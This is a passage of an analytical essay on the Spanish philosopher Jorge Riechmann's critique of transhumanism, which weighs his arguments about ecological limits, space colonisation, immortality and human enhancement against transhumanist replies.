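# Jorge Riechmann's critique of transhumanism

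## Jorge Riechmann, transhumanism and the idea of limits

Jorge Riechmann (born in Madrid in 1962) is a Spanish moral philosopher, poet and ecosocialist. For more than twenty years he has argued against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, bodily frailty and bounded intelligence. He sees this as an attempt to escape the human condition, in which we are mortal, fragile, and dependent on other people and on a living planet. He proposes accepting limits instead, in private life and in the economy. Riechmann came to the subject through ecology, and in his main lecture on transhumanism he first argues against a climatologist with a plan for solar power.

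### Career and works

According to *Jorge Riechmann*, a profile on the publisher Herder's website, Riechmann graduated in mathematics in Madrid in 1986 and then studied German literature in Berlin. In 2003 he was teaching moral philosophy at the University of Barcelona and doing research for an institute of Comisiones Obreras, a Spanish trade union confederation. By 2025, when he published *Sobre ambientalismos de lujo y ecologismos de emergencia*, he was teaching ethics and political philosophy at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid.

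Riechmann's politics are relevant to his argument. In *Tratar de comprender*, Riechmann (2013) defines socialism as aiming to stop labour being a commodity and to make the economy serve everyone's needs equally. Ecosocialism adds that production must be ecologically sustainable, which for him means giving up growth for growth's sake. One of his models is the Spanish Marxist Manuel Sacristán (1925–1985). Riechmann (2025) recalls in *Pensar con Manuel Sacristán* that Sacristán saw from about 1972 that the West was entering a crisis of civilisation.

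Riechmann's critique of transhumanism starts with *Un adiós para los astronautas* ("A Farewell to Astronauts"), a lecture he gave on Lanzarote in September 2003 and published in 2004. He developed it at greater length in *Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte* (2004) ("People Who Don't Want to Travel to Mars"), one of five books on self-restraint that he published between 2000 and 2009. His later trilogy on what he calls self-construction includes *Autoconstrucción* (2015), the middle volume, and *¿Vivir como buenos huérfanos?* (2017), the last, which its publisher presents as a case for the courage to accept one's own finitude.

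*Ética extramuros* ("Ethics Outside the Walls", 2016), a revised edition of *Interdependientes y ecodependientes*, sets out Riechmann's ecological ethics. *¿Triunfará el nuevo gnosticismo?* (2016), an article in the philosophy journal *Isegoría*, discusses synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genetic manipulation. It likens transhumanism to Gnosticism, the ancient religious belief that knowledge can free the mind from the body.

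### What transhumanists say they want

Advocates describe their aims in less dramatic language. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote up for the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, defines transhumanism as a movement that considers it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason, chiefly by making widely available technologies that would end ageing and greatly raise people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The definition also includes the study of the dangers of such technologies and the ethics of using them, which critics tend to leave out. The 2009 version of the *Transhumanist Declaration* says its signatories hope to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth. Six years earlier, Riechmann had already linked the wish to leave the Earth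 to the wish to leave the human body.

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities rather than to treat disease. A drug that restores a failing memory is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to remember more than she ever could. Many advocates doubt that this distinction matters much morally, since a vaccine also gives a healthy child something she was not born with. Taken far enough, enhancement would produce posthumans, beings that descend from humans or are made by them and no longer share the human condition. In a 2008 essay on why he would like to become posthuman, Bostrom names three capacities that could go far beyond the present human maximum: length of healthy life, cognition, and emotion. He expects that having more of these would make life better, and he does not present his wish as contempt for the life people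 have now.

The Singularity is the most ambitious version. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a coming period of explosive growth in machine intelligence. He dates it to about 2045 and expects that people would then merge with their machines and so transcend biology. Riechmann describes it as a growth of knowledge that will let humans cease to be biological organisms and free themselves from the material world. His account of leaving biology behind is fair, but the claim about the material world goes further than Kurzweil does, because a mind that runs on computers still needs physical hardware. Kurzweil also insists that the resulting civilisation would still be human.

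### A finite being on a finite planet

Riechmann starts from the idea of limits, which he calls the central idea of ecological thought. In his account, living sustainably means living within the limits of ecosystems. He sees two dimensions to the question of limits, one ecological and one anthropological. The ecological dimension is that the planet is finite, as are its stocks of ores and fossil fuels, the sunlight that reaches it, and the pace at which forests and soils renew themselves. The anthropological dimension concerns the finitude of human beings.

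Finitude, in this second sense, means that human life as a whole is limited. People have bodies that can be hurt, much of what happens to them is chance, and they die. Finitude also includes dependence, for which Riechmann uses two terms. Interdependence is people's dependence on one another, above all for care, most plainly in infancy, illness and old age. Ecodependence (*ecodependencia*) is their dependence on ecosystems and other living beings for food, air, water and everything else their bodies need.

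Riechmann argues that for limited beings in a limited biosphere, trying to ignore or remove limits will always end in disaster and will also put the kind of good life open to humans out of reach. This claim joins human and ecological limits, though people can exceed one without exceeding the other. A society of people with ordinary lifespans can wreck its climate, and someone who lived frugally to two hundred might do less damage than a frequent flyer who died at eighty. The claim also has two parts that need different kinds of support. The forecast of disaster is empirical, and the evidence for it mostly concerns ecological limits. The claim about the good life is a value judgement, which no amount of data about natural resources could settle.

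Riechmann's point about ecodependence does bear on some transhumanist hopes, because enhancement would not end human dependence on nature. A body that aged more slowly would still need food, and a mind in a data centre would need electricity, cooling and a supply of chips. Transhumanists who hope to leave dependence on nature behind therefore misdescribe their project. Those who hope only to live longer do not make this mistake, and the ecological argument alone gives them no reason to stop.

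*Ética extramuros* takes up the value question directly. Its ten chapters move from the general questions of ethics, through the human condition and a basic duty not to harm beings that can be harmed, to extinction, climate change and political resistance. The book starts from the premises that humans are interdependent and ecodependent, and that they are not the only species with value. Riechmann then restates the traditional questions of ethics, about the good life and about duty, in light of a third, how to inhabit the Earth during an ecological crisis. The first becomes what a good life is for a finite, vulnerable, dependent and mortal being under ecological constraints. The second becomes what we owe to people and other creatures far away in space and time. The title refers to walls because, for Riechmann, ethics has to reach beyond the circle of neighbours.

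In the first of these questions, Riechmann treats mortality and vulnerability as fixed, whereas transhumanists such as Bostrom would treat them as conditions to change. Riechmann can reasonably do this for people alive now, all of whom will need an answer before anyone cures ageing. But if he also wants the question to count against curing ageing, he needs a separate argument that mortality and vulnerability are worth keeping.

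### Thirteen thousand square kilometres of solar cells

The best worked example of what Riechmann means by refusing limits concerns a plan for dealing with the ecological crisis, rather than immortality. The plan came from Antonio Ruiz de Elvira, a climatologist and professor of physics at the University of Alcalá de Henares. He spoke at a course on climate change, energy and transport that Riechmann helped to organise at El Escorial, near Madrid, in the summer of 2000. Riechmann calls the plan probably the most interesting technological answer to the crisis, and prints a long extract from it.

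Ruiz de Elvira first granted the point about limits, saying that the Earth is a cage and that the greenhouse effect could be a catastrophe. But he did not expect human beings to become frugal, so the change would have to come from technology, and quickly. He proposed to run the country on photovoltaic cells and store the energy as hydrogen, split from sea water, for use in fuel-cell vehicles. He put the energy to be supplied at 1,300 terawatt-hours a year. Making hydrogen and turning it back into power loses half the energy, so the cells must generate 2,600 terawatt-hours. Panels in Spain work for about 2,000 hours a year, so this requires 1,300 gigawatts of capacity. At 100 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 13,000 square kilometres, or 2.6% of Spain's surface. He imagined a price of 40 trillion pesetas over forty years, about 240 billion euros, but considered most of it hardly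 a cost, since wages go straight back into the economy. The main raw material would be sand, with rarer elements needed in gram quantities.

In a question from the floor, Riechmann did not dispute the energy figures but said that the problem in the medium and long run is materials, which are subject to inexorable entropy. Clean power would not ease that problem unless society also changed its habits. He considered it unthinkable for nine or ten billion people each to have a private car, even if the cars were ultralight and emitted only water.

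Riechmann reports that the reply confirmed his suspicion that the plan relied on the possibility of colonising other worlds, whose resources would make up for the degradation of materials on Earth. The only words he quotes on this point come from the lecture, where Ruiz de Elvira says that maintaining population, comfort and short working hours will take massive doses of energy. The quotation does not mention other planets, so Riechmann's account of the discussion is the only source for that part of the answer.

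From this he draws a general conclusion, that no one can be a consistent productivist (a believer in endless growth of output) without being ready to treat the Earth as disposable. The steps appear to be these:

1. A productivist wants output to go on growing without end, in physical and not just monetary terms.
2. The Earth holds a finite stock of materials, and use degrades them.
3. So growth must at some point draw on materials from beyond the Earth.
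4. Whoever accepts that is treating the Earth as something to use up and leave.

The first three steps hold without any appeal to entropy. An economy whose use of materials grew by 2% a year would be using about 400 million times as much after a thousand years, which would exhaust any finite stock. Economists who believe in growth often mean growth in value, with less material used per unit of value. Riechmann's wording excludes them, which keeps the argument valid but means it doesn't apply to many believers in growth.

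Ruiz de Elvira may be one of them. In the passage Riechmann quotes, he assumes that population and comfort stay at a given level. Extending that comfort to the whole world would take a great deal more material, but material use would then level off. After that, people could be forced off the planet only if materials run down however much energy there is, as the second half of step 2 claims.

### Do materials run down?

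In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that economies run by turning useful energy and matter into waste. During the 1970s he developed the point about matter into a proposed fourth law of thermodynamics. It applies to closed systems, which exchange energy but not matter with their surroundings, and the Earth is very nearly one. He claimed that matter in such a system must gradually become unavailable because complete recycling is impossible. For example, nobody will ever gather up the particles of metal and rubber that wear off coins and tyres.

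Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, replied in a 1999 article in *Ecological Economics* that no such law exists. Under the second law, entropy cannot fall in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter. But the Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat, and this energy flow makes it possible to concentrate scattered materials. The biosphere has recycled its nutrients this way for billions of years. Recycling also doesn't have to be perfect. Ayres imagined an economy with a large store of waste, from which it recovers as much material each year as it loses. If 2% of the material in use becomes waste each year and people can recover only 0.1% of the waste annually, the waste grows until it is twenty times the stock in use, after which losses and recovery balance.

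Ayres is right about the physics. The least work needed to extract one mole of a substance from a dilute mixture is roughly *RT* ln(1/*x*), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature and *x* the substance's share of the mixture. Because of the logarithm, this minimum grows very slowly as the mixture becomes more dilute. For copper at one part in a million, leaving chemical bonds aside, it is about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Actual extraction takes far more energy. Getting that kilogram requires processing about a thousand tonnes of rock, and if crushing takes ten kilowatt-hours a tonne, crushing alone uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Diluting the copper another thousandfold would raise the theoretical minimum by half but multiply the crushing energy by a thousand.

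So dissipation sets no hard limit when energy is abundant, though countering it takes energy. It also caps the size of the economy, since in the example above only one part in twenty-one of the material is ever in use. Riechmann could use that limit in his argument, but it does not require anyone to go to Jupiter, and his inference fails for someone who wants a comfortable, high-energy society of constant size.

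Georgescu-Roegen's stronger claim would not have helped Riechmann much anyway. If matter inevitably became unavailable, the solar-powered steady-state economy that Riechmann prefers would also run down, only later. Riechmann answers that sustainability concerns a few human generations, not eternity, but over that period Ruiz de Elvira does not need other planets either.

Step 4 also has a gap, because a person might want to mine asteroids to spare the Earth. Riechmann thinks the attempt would consume so many resources that the Earth would suffer anyway. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about resource use and does not follow from the idea of growth.

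The dispute over Spain's solar future has since resumed. Emilio Santiago Muíño and Héctor Tejero argue in *España contra el desierto* (2026) that the country can become the energy superpower of a decarbonised Europe; Ruiz de Elvira had also expected it to export energy. In *¿La tecnología nos salvará del desierto?*, Riechmann (2026) rejects their promise of "radical abundance" and defends sufficiency. He again cites biophysical limits, but adds that other forms of life need ecological space of their own and that limiting irrigation, which Santiago Muíño and Tejero themselves favour, will mean smaller harvests. The last two points are stronger than his argument from the entropy of materials. Engineers with unlimited clean power could in principle recover copper from ordinary rock, but they would still need land to mine it.

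## Transhumanism as flight from the human condition

The solar plan that Riechmann heard at El Escorial was, in his view, one case of a wider pattern. Riechmann argues in his Lanzarote lecture that people are using technology to run away from their own finitude, and that colonising space is only one way of doing so. His adjective for the pattern is *antropófugo*, "fleeing the human", and he counts four flights:

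- from the limits to growth, through new energy sources such as nuclear fusion and through nanotechnology;
- from the Earth, by colonising other worlds;
- from human nature, by creating posthumans through genetic engineering or the joining of people with machines;
- from society, into cyberspace.

Riechmann discusses the flight into cyberspace only in a line and a footnote. There he quotes the historian Bruce Mazlish, who suggests that people in computer-made worlds believe they have left their animal nature behind.

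Riechmann takes the link between leaving the Earth and remaking the body from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), written shortly after the first artificial satellite went into orbit, Arendt called the Earth the quintessence of the human condition, since it may be the only place where people can move and breathe without artificial help. She saw the same wish to escape in spaceflight, in attempts to create life in a test tube and in the hope of living far beyond a hundred. She wrote that the future human whom scientists promised seemed possessed by a "rebellion against human existence as it has been given". Riechmann agrees with her that whether to go ahead is a political question, which scientists have no special authority to settle. He adds the flight from the limits to growth to her account. Arendt also left open whether people should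 want to replace the existence they were given, whereas Riechmann says that an exodus from humanity is neither inevitable nor desirable.

Riechmann's alternative to the four flights is self-restraint (*autocontención*), in which individuals and societies deliberately limit their desires, consumption and power. He calls the opposite project "technological self-transcendence", the drive to escape the human condition by moving into space and into transhuman bodies. He thinks energy shows the contrast best. Sunlight is diffuse and arrives at a rate people can't control, so a society that runs on it has to accept a limit to growth, while one that hopes for nuclear fusion can keep imagining endless growth.

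Riechmann admits that this is a rough first sketch. Its weak point is the idea of a single movement, since many people want fusion power but don't want to become posthuman. His evidence for a shared motive is that some writers do combine the flights. Robert Jastrow, who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, imagined a scientist who copies his mind into a computer and escapes the weakness of the flesh, free to wander among the stars. The roboticist Hans Moravec fits the description best, since he expected artificial descendants to replace humanity altogether and thought that not much would be lost. But Jastrow and Moravec are extreme cases, and their views are weak evidence of what motivates most people who work on fusion or ageing.

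Riechmann also criticises attempts to escape the human condition by returning to the past. He spends several pages on John Zerzan, an American anarchist who places the golden age before language, art and farming. Riechmann objects that a return to that age would leave about 5.9 billion people with no means of survival, and that nobody can unlearn language. Since he regards humans as creatures of the border, neither animals nor gods nor machines, trying to return to an animal state is also an evasion. His objections to Zerzan make it hard to dismiss him as someone who simply dislikes technology.

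### Leaving for Mars

Riechmann's main practical argument against fleeing the Earth is that it would be what he calls an all-or-nothing wager. Fossil fuels can be used only once. People can use them to convert their societies to solar energy or to attempt a leap into space, but probably not for both. A serious attempt at space would use so much of them that the Earth could no longer support an advanced civilisation, so if the attempt failed, people would have no such civilisation to return to.

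To show the scale, Riechmann says that a space shuttle used 1.2 million litres of liquid hydrogen and 400,000 litres of oxygen in the first two minutes of a single take-off. That much hydrogen weighs about 85 tonnes and contains roughly 10 terajoules of energy, which the world now uses in less than a second. The hydrogen for ten thousand launches would contain about as much energy as the world uses in a couple of hours. Rockets, habitats and decades of resupply would add a great deal to this, but fuel alone does not force a choice between solar panels and a base on Mars.

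The wager works much better as an argument against evacuating the Earth. Lifting eight billion people into orbit, seven to a shuttle, would take more than a billion launches, and the hydrogen for them would equal about twenty years of the world's energy use. A few hundred settlers might manage to leave, but the Earth would not be disposable for everyone else.

He returned to the subject in *Hay mucha desesperación en aceptar como válido el imposible de colonizar Marte* (2025), an interview with the online magazine Lecturas Sumergidas about his book *Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte*. He sees a good deal of desperation in people's willingness to believe in something as impossible as colonising Mars. He would postpone space adventures until people have put things right on Earth. He took a similar position in 2003, when he said goodbye to astronauts "at least for a few human generations".

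In the book, Riechmann also relies on two scientists, whom Lecturas Sumergidas quotes. The planetary scientist Jorge Hernández Bernal thinks people are closer to having nothing to eat than to living on Mars. Esther Lázaro, of Spain's Centre for Astrobiology, cites Mars's cold, low pressure, lack of oxygen and radiation, and concludes that conditions on Earth will always be better, however bad they become. She thinks crewed missions may happen, but not large colonies. Her comparison is a strong objection to treating Mars as a refuge from ecological damage. It also weakens the case for Mars as insurance, because Earth would still have air and water after an asteroid strike, but it doesn't affect the case for going there to explore.

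### Prometheans and Gnostics

One of Riechmann's two names for the thinking behind the flights is Prometheanism (*prometeísmo*), the overestimation of the human power to reshape nature and society through reason, science and technology. He sees it at the root of Stalinism, Nazism and the push towards the transhuman. He compares it to individual overconfidence, using a result reported by the essayist Nassim Taleb. When psychologists ask people for a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown number, the number should fall outside the range 2% of the time, but it does so 15% to 45% of the time. Pessimists are also prone to overconfidence. In 2003 Riechmann said that oil was close to running out, but twenty years later the world was producing considerably more of it.

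Riechmann also calls transhumanism the new Gnosticism. The Gnostics of the Roman Empire held that a clumsy or wicked maker had created the material world, and that the soul was a divine spark locked up in the body until a higher knowledge, *gnosis*, released it. In the modern version, science and technology are supposed to release it. Riechmann credits the modern comparison to the philosophers Hans Jonas and John Gray. Gray believes that the Gnostic faith in liberating knowledge has become the predominant religion of our time. Jonas was mainly interested in the feeling of homelessness. In his account, modern science removed purposes from nature, which left people to create meaning by an act of will, alone in a universe that no longer supported their values.

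Riechmann argues that people who no longer feel at home in the world take refuge in the hope that technoscience will let them remake it and themselves. He uses "technoscience" to mean the fusion of science and technology, since the 1940s, into one enterprise that pursues profit and power as well as knowledge.

A person can have a Promethean's overconfidence in human abilities without a Gnostic's contempt for the body, and vice versa. An engineer who wants to dam every river may be fond of her body, and a hermit who longs to leave his body may have no faith in engineering. Riechmann often conflates the two faults. For instance, he draws a single "Gnostic arc" from geoengineering to human enhancement, though cooling the planet would not free anyone from matter.

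Of the people Riechmann criticises, the British scientist J. D. Bernal fits both descriptions best. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), whose subtitle calls these three the enemies of the rational soul, he foresaw surgeons giving people mechanical bodies and, in the longer run, the end of individuality and of death. He also sketched colonies in space, so he combined two of the flights long before Jastrow. Kurzweil is certainly a Promethean, but he looks forward to redesigned and virtual bodies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he despises having a body. José Luis Cordeiro, a Venezuelan futurist who taught at Singularity University in Silicon Valley, overrated human power when he told his students that they belonged to the first generation of immortals. Yet he has mostly hoped to achieve immortality by rejuvenating the body, so he does not regard it as a prison.

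Riechmann also criticises two writers on the left. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek complain that capitalism holds back the productive forces. They want to turn capitalism's material base to common ends instead of destroying it, and to go beyond the limits of the Earth and of "our immediate bodily forms". They accept the Promethean label, calling for a "Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment". (The Spanish version that Riechmann quotes has the harsher "absolute" for "maximal".) But they add that nobody can predict the exact results, so this politics has to rely on probabilities and improvisation. Since Riechmann defines Prometheanism as an overestimate of human power, this disclaimer counts in their favour, although it is hard to see how they could pursue mastery of a whole society so modestly in practice.

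Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropian movement that Riechmann mocks in his lecture, rejects the Gnostic charge. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), he replies that transhumanists do not loathe the body. He says they typically want to choose its form, and most accept that a mind needs some physical medium, though not necessarily neurons. This reply works well for anyone who hopes to live longer or see better, but less well for Jastrow, who explicitly spoke of liberation from the flesh.

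### Health and immortality

Riechmann takes his argument from impossibility from Franz Hinkelammert, a German-born economist and theologian who worked in Costa Rica and published *Crítica de la razón utópica* in 1984. As Riechmann applies it to transhumanism, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can improve their health, but they cannot become immortal.
2. Modern societies tend to take a perfect and impossible state as a target and approach it step by step, without ever arriving.
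3. Next to the target, whatever exists looks like a defect, so people sacrifice it in order to get closer.
4. An impossible ideal should therefore serve as a limit, and not as a goal that progress has yet to reach.

Hinkelammert's own examples include perfect competition and perfect planning. Economists can use these as models, much as physicists use a frictionless plane, but a government that tries to approximate them may wreck a society. He still wants people to keep their utopias. He thinks impossible ideals drive historical change, because imagining a perfectly free or equal society makes people notice what they could change now.

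Step 3 is not true in general. No country is likely to bring road deaths to zero and keep them there, yet Sweden has aimed at zero since 1997 and its roads are among the safest in the world. Approaching an impossible target becomes destructive when people give it so much weight that nothing else counts. People are more likely to make that mistake about immortality than about road safety. Anyone who places infinite value on endless life ought to accept any finite harm, to herself or to others, for the slightest increase in her chance of it. Hinkelammert's warning applies to her, but most people who would like to live longer do not reason this way.

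Step 1 is true, but it rules out less than Riechmann suggests. If medicine stopped ageing completely and people kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy young adult, say one in 2,000, they would live another 2,000 years on average. Fewer than one in a hundred would live another 10,000 years, and all of them would eventually die. Stopping ageing may also be impossible, but that is a question for biologists, and the fact that everyone must eventually die does not settle it.

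In his lecture Riechmann argues more moderately that one can hope to reach eighty in reasonable health without wanting to live for eight hundred years. Differences of degree matter, and a limit can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that accepting a heart transplant commits you to accepting everything else. But it helps the moderate transhumanist just as much, because one can also hope for a healthy 120 without wanting eight hundred, and Riechmann gives no reason to stop short of 120.

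More replies that transhumanists seek continual improvement with no final state, not perfection. This answers the charge that they are pursuing a perfect being, but it leaves them open to another part of Hinkelammert's critique, since the myth he attacks most often is endless progress. Someone who always wants the next improvement may find her present life as disappointing as someone who compares it with perfection does.

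### Is transhumanism nihilist?

Riechmann also calls transhumanism one of the most threatening forms of nihilism in this century. He argues that uncertainty and anxiety belong to the human condition, so technoscience can free people from them only by abolishing that condition, which is what transhumanists are trying to do. He therefore considers any project to abolish human imperfection nihilist. He borrows the old religious image of people as cracked vessels, and says that transhumanists dream of replacing the cracked pot with a stainless steel one, or better still a Thermomix, a food processor that also cooks. He would rather people worked on themselves through compassion, education and politics.

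The problem is the word "only". In the same article, Riechmann praises anaesthesia, the bicycle and the washing machine. Anaesthesia removed one of the great terrors of earlier lives, and patients remained human. His argument requires transhumanists to remove all the anxieties of being human, and few of their proposals come close. The people in the example above who never age would still have bodies, depend on others, suffer accidents and lose friends.

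Riechmann also uses the word "nihilism" for a willingness to put human life on Earth at risk for the sake of knowledge, domination or profit. This is a charge of recklessness, and it may well be true of an oil company whose directors have never thought about posthumans. It does not show that wanting to change the human condition is nihilist.

Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) denies that such a wish has to involve contempt for humans. Bostrom argues that dignity depends on what a being is and has the potential to become, not on how it came about, so posthumans could have dignity without humans losing theirs. He adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. He answers bioethicists who speak of life as a gift by saying that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and that people need not accept cancer or dementia. This answer also applies to Arendt. His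 arguments show that human and posthuman dignity are compatible, but not that humans have good reason to bring posthumans about or that posthumans would treat them well.

In *Trite Truths About Technology* (2011), a reply to the theologian Ted Peters, the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford warned that refuting the most extreme versions of transhumanism does not refute the moderate ones. Riechmann is open to this objection. His charge of nihilism fits Moravec, who would not mind if humanity disappeared, but not a doctor who wants people to be healthy at 110. He could answer that the extremists are influential, since Google made Kurzweil a director of engineering and *Time* put the year in which "man becomes immortal" on its cover in 2011. Their influence is a good reason to criticise them, but not to attribute their views to other transhumanists.

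### What the Singularity involves

The Singularity combines three claims: machines will surpass human intellect, humans will merge with machines, and minds will leave biology. Any of these could come true without the others. Merging has already begun in a modest way with cochlear implants, which connect a small processor to a nerve but do not make their users any less mortal.

Riechmann directs most of his criticism at the idea that minds could leave their biological bodies. He classes copying a brain's contents into a computer as "semi-personal" immortality, and he sees echoes of Plato and Descartes in Jastrow's premise that the mind is the essence of a person. If the copying left the original person alive, there would also be two of them, and the one with the body would still die.

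Riechmann also considers the idea a dangerous distraction. He calls the present century, in which industrial societies collide with ecological limits, the Century of the Great Test. He says the ship has already hit the iceberg and people should be organising the evacuation. This argument about priorities would hold even if the copying worked, but its force depends on how much money and attention such projects take from ecological work, and he gives no estimate.

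AI progress up to late 2026 bears on the claim about intellect, because AI systems now outdo human experts at a growing range of intellectual work, including research mathematics. This progress is no evidence that a person could merge with a machine or survive as software, so the other two claims remain open. Moravec's future, in which machines take over from people, does not require merging or survival as software. It could happen even if nobody wanted to flee the human condition, and then Riechmann's diagnosis of motives would not help to prevent it.

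## What would count as a better human being?

Most people who favour human enhancement want stronger bodies, better memories or healthier children, and do not expect to become software. Riechmann asks them what standard makes the altered human being better than the old one in *¿Triunfará el nuevo gnosticismo?*, where he attacks a mixed group of philosophers, futurists and biologists.

### Philosophers, futurists and biologists

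The most important of them is John Harris, the British philosopher who wrote *Enhancing Evolution* (2007). Riechmann quotes a newspaper article in which Harris says that the capacity to shape our destiny according to our desires makes us human, and that genetics gives us the means. Riechmann thinks Nietzsche would have agreed, and finds the prospect gloomy. Harris usually argues from more ordinary benefits. In *Getting better all the time*, Harris (2007) maintains that people have a moral duty to use genetic technology to make others healthier, more intelligent and longer-lived. One of his examples is a Caltech laboratory trying to engineer cells to resist HIV and cancer.

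Ian Pearson, a British futurologist, is easier to criticise. Riechmann quotes a newspaper's summary of his forecast, in which a genetically optimised *Homo optimus* merges with *Homo cyberneticus* to produce *Homo hybridus*, who thinks partly with a brain and partly with computers. A further merger with conscious robots produces *Homo machinus*. By that stage individuals share consciousness, and nobody dies because everyone has endless copies.

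Riechmann relies on Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, for his account of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Diéguez reads Sloterdijk's *Rules for the Human Park* (1999) as arguing that the humanist project of taming people through books had failed and that a policy of breeding should replace it. The sentence quoted as evidence describes a politician who weaves together the most useful traits of willingly governable people. But in that sentence Sloterdijk is explaining Plato's *Statesman*, which compares ruling to weaving, so it is weak evidence of what he himself wanted politicians to do.

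The biologist Ginés Morata, who works on the campus of Riechmann's university, told a newspaper in 2008 that people would soon be able to redesign themselves, and asked who could say they wouldn't be able to grow wings in five hundred years. Riechmann would prefer people to dream of controlling their cruelty to one another. He calls the American geneticists Craig Venter and George Church big children, much cleverer than their critics, who tip out their Lego to build the most impressive thing their friends have ever seen. He attributes grandiose transhumanist plans to them but quotes neither, so readers can't check the claim against their own words.

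### The missing standard

Riechmann makes his main objection in a single parenthesis. Anyone who proposes to improve human beings needs a criterion of improvement, and he thinks this has to be a normative concept of human nature, an idea of what human beings ought to be like. But the improvers reject any such concept, so they must either accept one, which might rule out some of their plans, or stop calling their changes improvements.

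In a footnote he adds a case he finds thought-provoking. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf lesbian couple, wanted a deaf child, so they conceived a son, born in 2001, with sperm from a friend with five generations of deafness in his family. They saw deafness as an identity and said that a hearing child would be a blessing, but a deaf child a special blessing. If no norm of human nature makes hearing better than deafness, it is hard to see how an advocate of enhancement could object to their choice.

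Harris arguably does have an idea of human nature. A reviewer in The New Atlantis (2008) noticed that, for Harris, enhancing ourselves is what humans do, so refusing to do it would deny our humanity. But this idea can't serve as a criterion for a better human being, because people who shape their destiny badly exercise the same capacity as people who shape it well. Harris's case for resistance to HIV rests instead on the claim that people with that resistance would be better off.

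Julian Savulescu and his colleagues at Oxford hold a welfarist account, which defines an enhancement as any state of a person's body or mind that raises her chance of leading a good life in her circumstances. In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) conversely define a disability as a stable trait that significantly lowers someone's well-being in given circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. It doesn't matter whether the trait is normal for the species. Everyone has some disabilities in this sense, and poor impulse control may be a worse one than a missing arm.

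Savulescu and Kahane discuss the deaf couple by name. They think deafness usually makes life worse, because a deaf person can't hear music or voices and has a harder time getting by in a world that relies on speech. But it might be a trivial disability for someone who lives entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. For some deaf adults, whose projects depend on being deaf, gaining hearing could be a disability. So one can use the account to assess the couple's choice without a norm for the species, provided one knows enough about the life the child was likely to lead.

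The case is a poor test in one respect, because with another donor the couple would have had a different child, so they did not make their son worse off. To criticise them, a welfarist needs a further principle, such as Savulescu and Kahane's principle that parents have a significant moral reason to select the child who can expect the most well-being. Wallis (2019), in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one’s child?*, starts instead from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's view that disability is a mere difference, neither good nor bad in itself. If Barnes is right about deafness, Savulescu and Kahane's principle gives the couple no reason to prefer a hearing child.

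Barnes and Savulescu disagree about well-being, which the medical ethicist Anna Hirsch sees as the weak point of the whole account. In *Well-being and enhancement* (2025), she objects that its defenders never say what well-being is. It might be pleasure, getting what one wants, or having goods such as knowledge and friendship that are worthwhile whether or not one wants them. Which changes count as enhancements depends on the theory. If well-being depends on a person's own attitudes, nobody can say in advance that a given change would be an enhancement for her. Savulescu and Kahane reply that the theories mostly agree about particular cases, since hardly anyone denies that chronic pain makes a life worse.

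Riechmann's dilemma therefore fails as he states it, because a criterion of improvement need not come from human nature. A weaker version survives, in which anyone proposing an improvement must explain what makes a life good, and the need for that explanation grows with the size of the change. Preventing asthma is an improvement under all the main theories of the good life, but whether *Homo machinus* would be one depends on the theory. A shared consciousness might contain a great deal of pleasure, but someone who counts friendship among the basic goods would object that friendship requires two separate people.

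### Poplars and raccoons

Riechmann makes the same point more persuasively by asking what a good tree is. In 1999 the journal *Nature Biotechnology* published a paper on genetically altered quaking aspens, a kind of poplar, with a commentary by Ron Sederoff called "Building better trees with antisense". An antisense gene blocks one of the plant's own genes. The altered aspens made less lignin, the substance that stiffens wood, grew faster and produced more cellulose. Removing lignin from pulp is expensive for paper mills, so Sederoff called these trees better.

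Riechmann counters this with a long passage from *A Sand County Almanac* by Aldo Leopold, the American forester and ecologist. Leopold bought a wood and found that it had almost as many tree diseases as trees. Then he noticed that animals depended on these diseases. A fungus had weakened the roots of a maple, a storm had half toppled it, and raccoons hid underneath, where a hunter could not dig them out. Grouse sheltered from the snow among the dead leaves of fallen oaks and ate the galls that wasps had caused. Golden warblers nested in holes in dead stumps over the water. Riechmann concludes that a sick tree may be a good tree for the richness of an ecosystem.

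Neither answer is about what is good for the tree. Sederoff's aspens are good for paper companies and Leopold's maple is good for raccoons, but the fungus did the maple no good. A person's own good has to come first. Her illness may give nurses work and her friends a chance to be kind, but nobody would withhold a cure for those reasons. The example therefore can't show that human frailty is worth keeping or support accepting our imperfections, if that is how Riechmann wants to use it.

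The paper mill example shows how easily "better" can mean "better for somebody else". Riechmann quotes the Italian geneticist Edoardo Boncinelli, who predicted in 2008 that within twenty years people would alter their genome because they would want humans to be longer-lived, healthier, more productive and more intelligent. Of these traits, "more productive" is another case of "better for somebody else". Riechmann finds the same attitude in Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, who complained that the average Briton was too base for the everyday work of modern civilisation. Riechmann answers that the fault may lie with the civilisation. Welfarists can accept this, since their account leaves open whether to change a person or her surroundings.

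Leopold's wood also suggests that a trait can be a defect in one setting and useful in another, which is true of people too. A variant of the gene CCR5 makes it harder for HIV to enter cells but, as *Disease Resistance and the Definition of Genetic Enhancement* notes, also seems to make people more susceptible to West Nile virus. Whether parents would help a child by giving her the variant depends on which virus she is more likely to encounter.

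### An army without mustard gas

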